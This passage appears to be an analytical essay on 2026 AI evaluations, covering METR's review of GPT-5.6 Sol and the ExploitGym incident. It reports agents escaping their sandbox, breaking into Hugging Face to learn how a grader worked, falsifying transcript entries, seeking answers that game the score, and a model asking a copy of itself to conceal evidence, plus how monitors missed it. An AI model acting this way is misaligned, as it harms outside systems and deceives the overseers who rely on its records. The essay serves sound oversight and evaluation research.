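METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right, but METR's independent test contributed little to this main conclusion. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would have been more informative than any rule for scoring the original runs.

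### Why fewer offences could be bad news

METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR warned that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved far less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which this model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence.

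Transformer describes a similar ambiguity in tests by Apollo Research, another organisation with early access. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have noticed less often, or noticed without mentioning it.

This warning applies to the much lower rates of cheating that auditors have since found in newer models. High and low rates can both be worrying, but counting offences is still useful if we also ask how the number fell. A fall is more convincing if the developer did not train against the monitor that measured it. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. It also acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

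OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A grader that checked only the answer

A few weeks later, in July 2026, agents in another evaluation, an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove most of the activity, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give another in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

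In each ExploitGym task, the agent must obtain a secret string by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI's grader checked only the string. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the string for any task without exploiting the flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting these strings. That score would not have measured its ability to exploit the flaws.

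The agents held back because they had read the benchmark's public paper and expected the grader to also check how they got the string. They spent days trying to make a cheated answer appear legitimate. The later investigation found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas The Decoder, a news site, had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. OpenAI notes that none of this could have improved the agents' scores.

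Tasks that may have had no solution played a large part in the incident. No OpenAI model had previously solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A sudden run of passes on these unsolved tasks would have been a good reason to read the transcripts.

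The agents attempted elaborate deception because they believed their method would be checked, but the grader OpenAI actually used would have accepted the cheated answers at once. The incident is therefore not evidence that checking the method made matters worse, though it does show that such a check needs a record the agent cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All the falsified entries they noticed were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

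OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that no observed attempt to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. The agents' written reasoning was a better source in this case, because it described the attempted deception openly and the agents showed little interest in altering it.

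### What revealed the behaviour

The score played no part in the discovery. OpenAI's two accounts describe a series of other signals:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July alert did not grasp the significance of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that stopping the run was not required |
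| 5 July | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI took the affected service offline, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

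According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Most of the earlier failures were failures to escalate. People had seen three warnings before the break-in, so a more sensitive detector might only have produced another warning.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle something new.

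The outside investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six closely matched questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The seven did not cover other topics, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

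They checked how complete their evidence was by drawing 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who receives records from someone else could use this method. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript including the cost of analysing the message board.

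### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

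The new rule makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. With 20,000 honest agents, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 20 alerts, each with a half-hour deadline. If staff often have to pause harmless work, they will be under pressure to raise the alert threshold. It would therefore be useful to record how many pauses were unnecessary and to audit some runs that raised no alert.

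OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a direct cause of the incident, since the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. But because the graders are part of the reward, OpenAI will need other checks, kept out of training, to tell whether its agents have really learned to stop.
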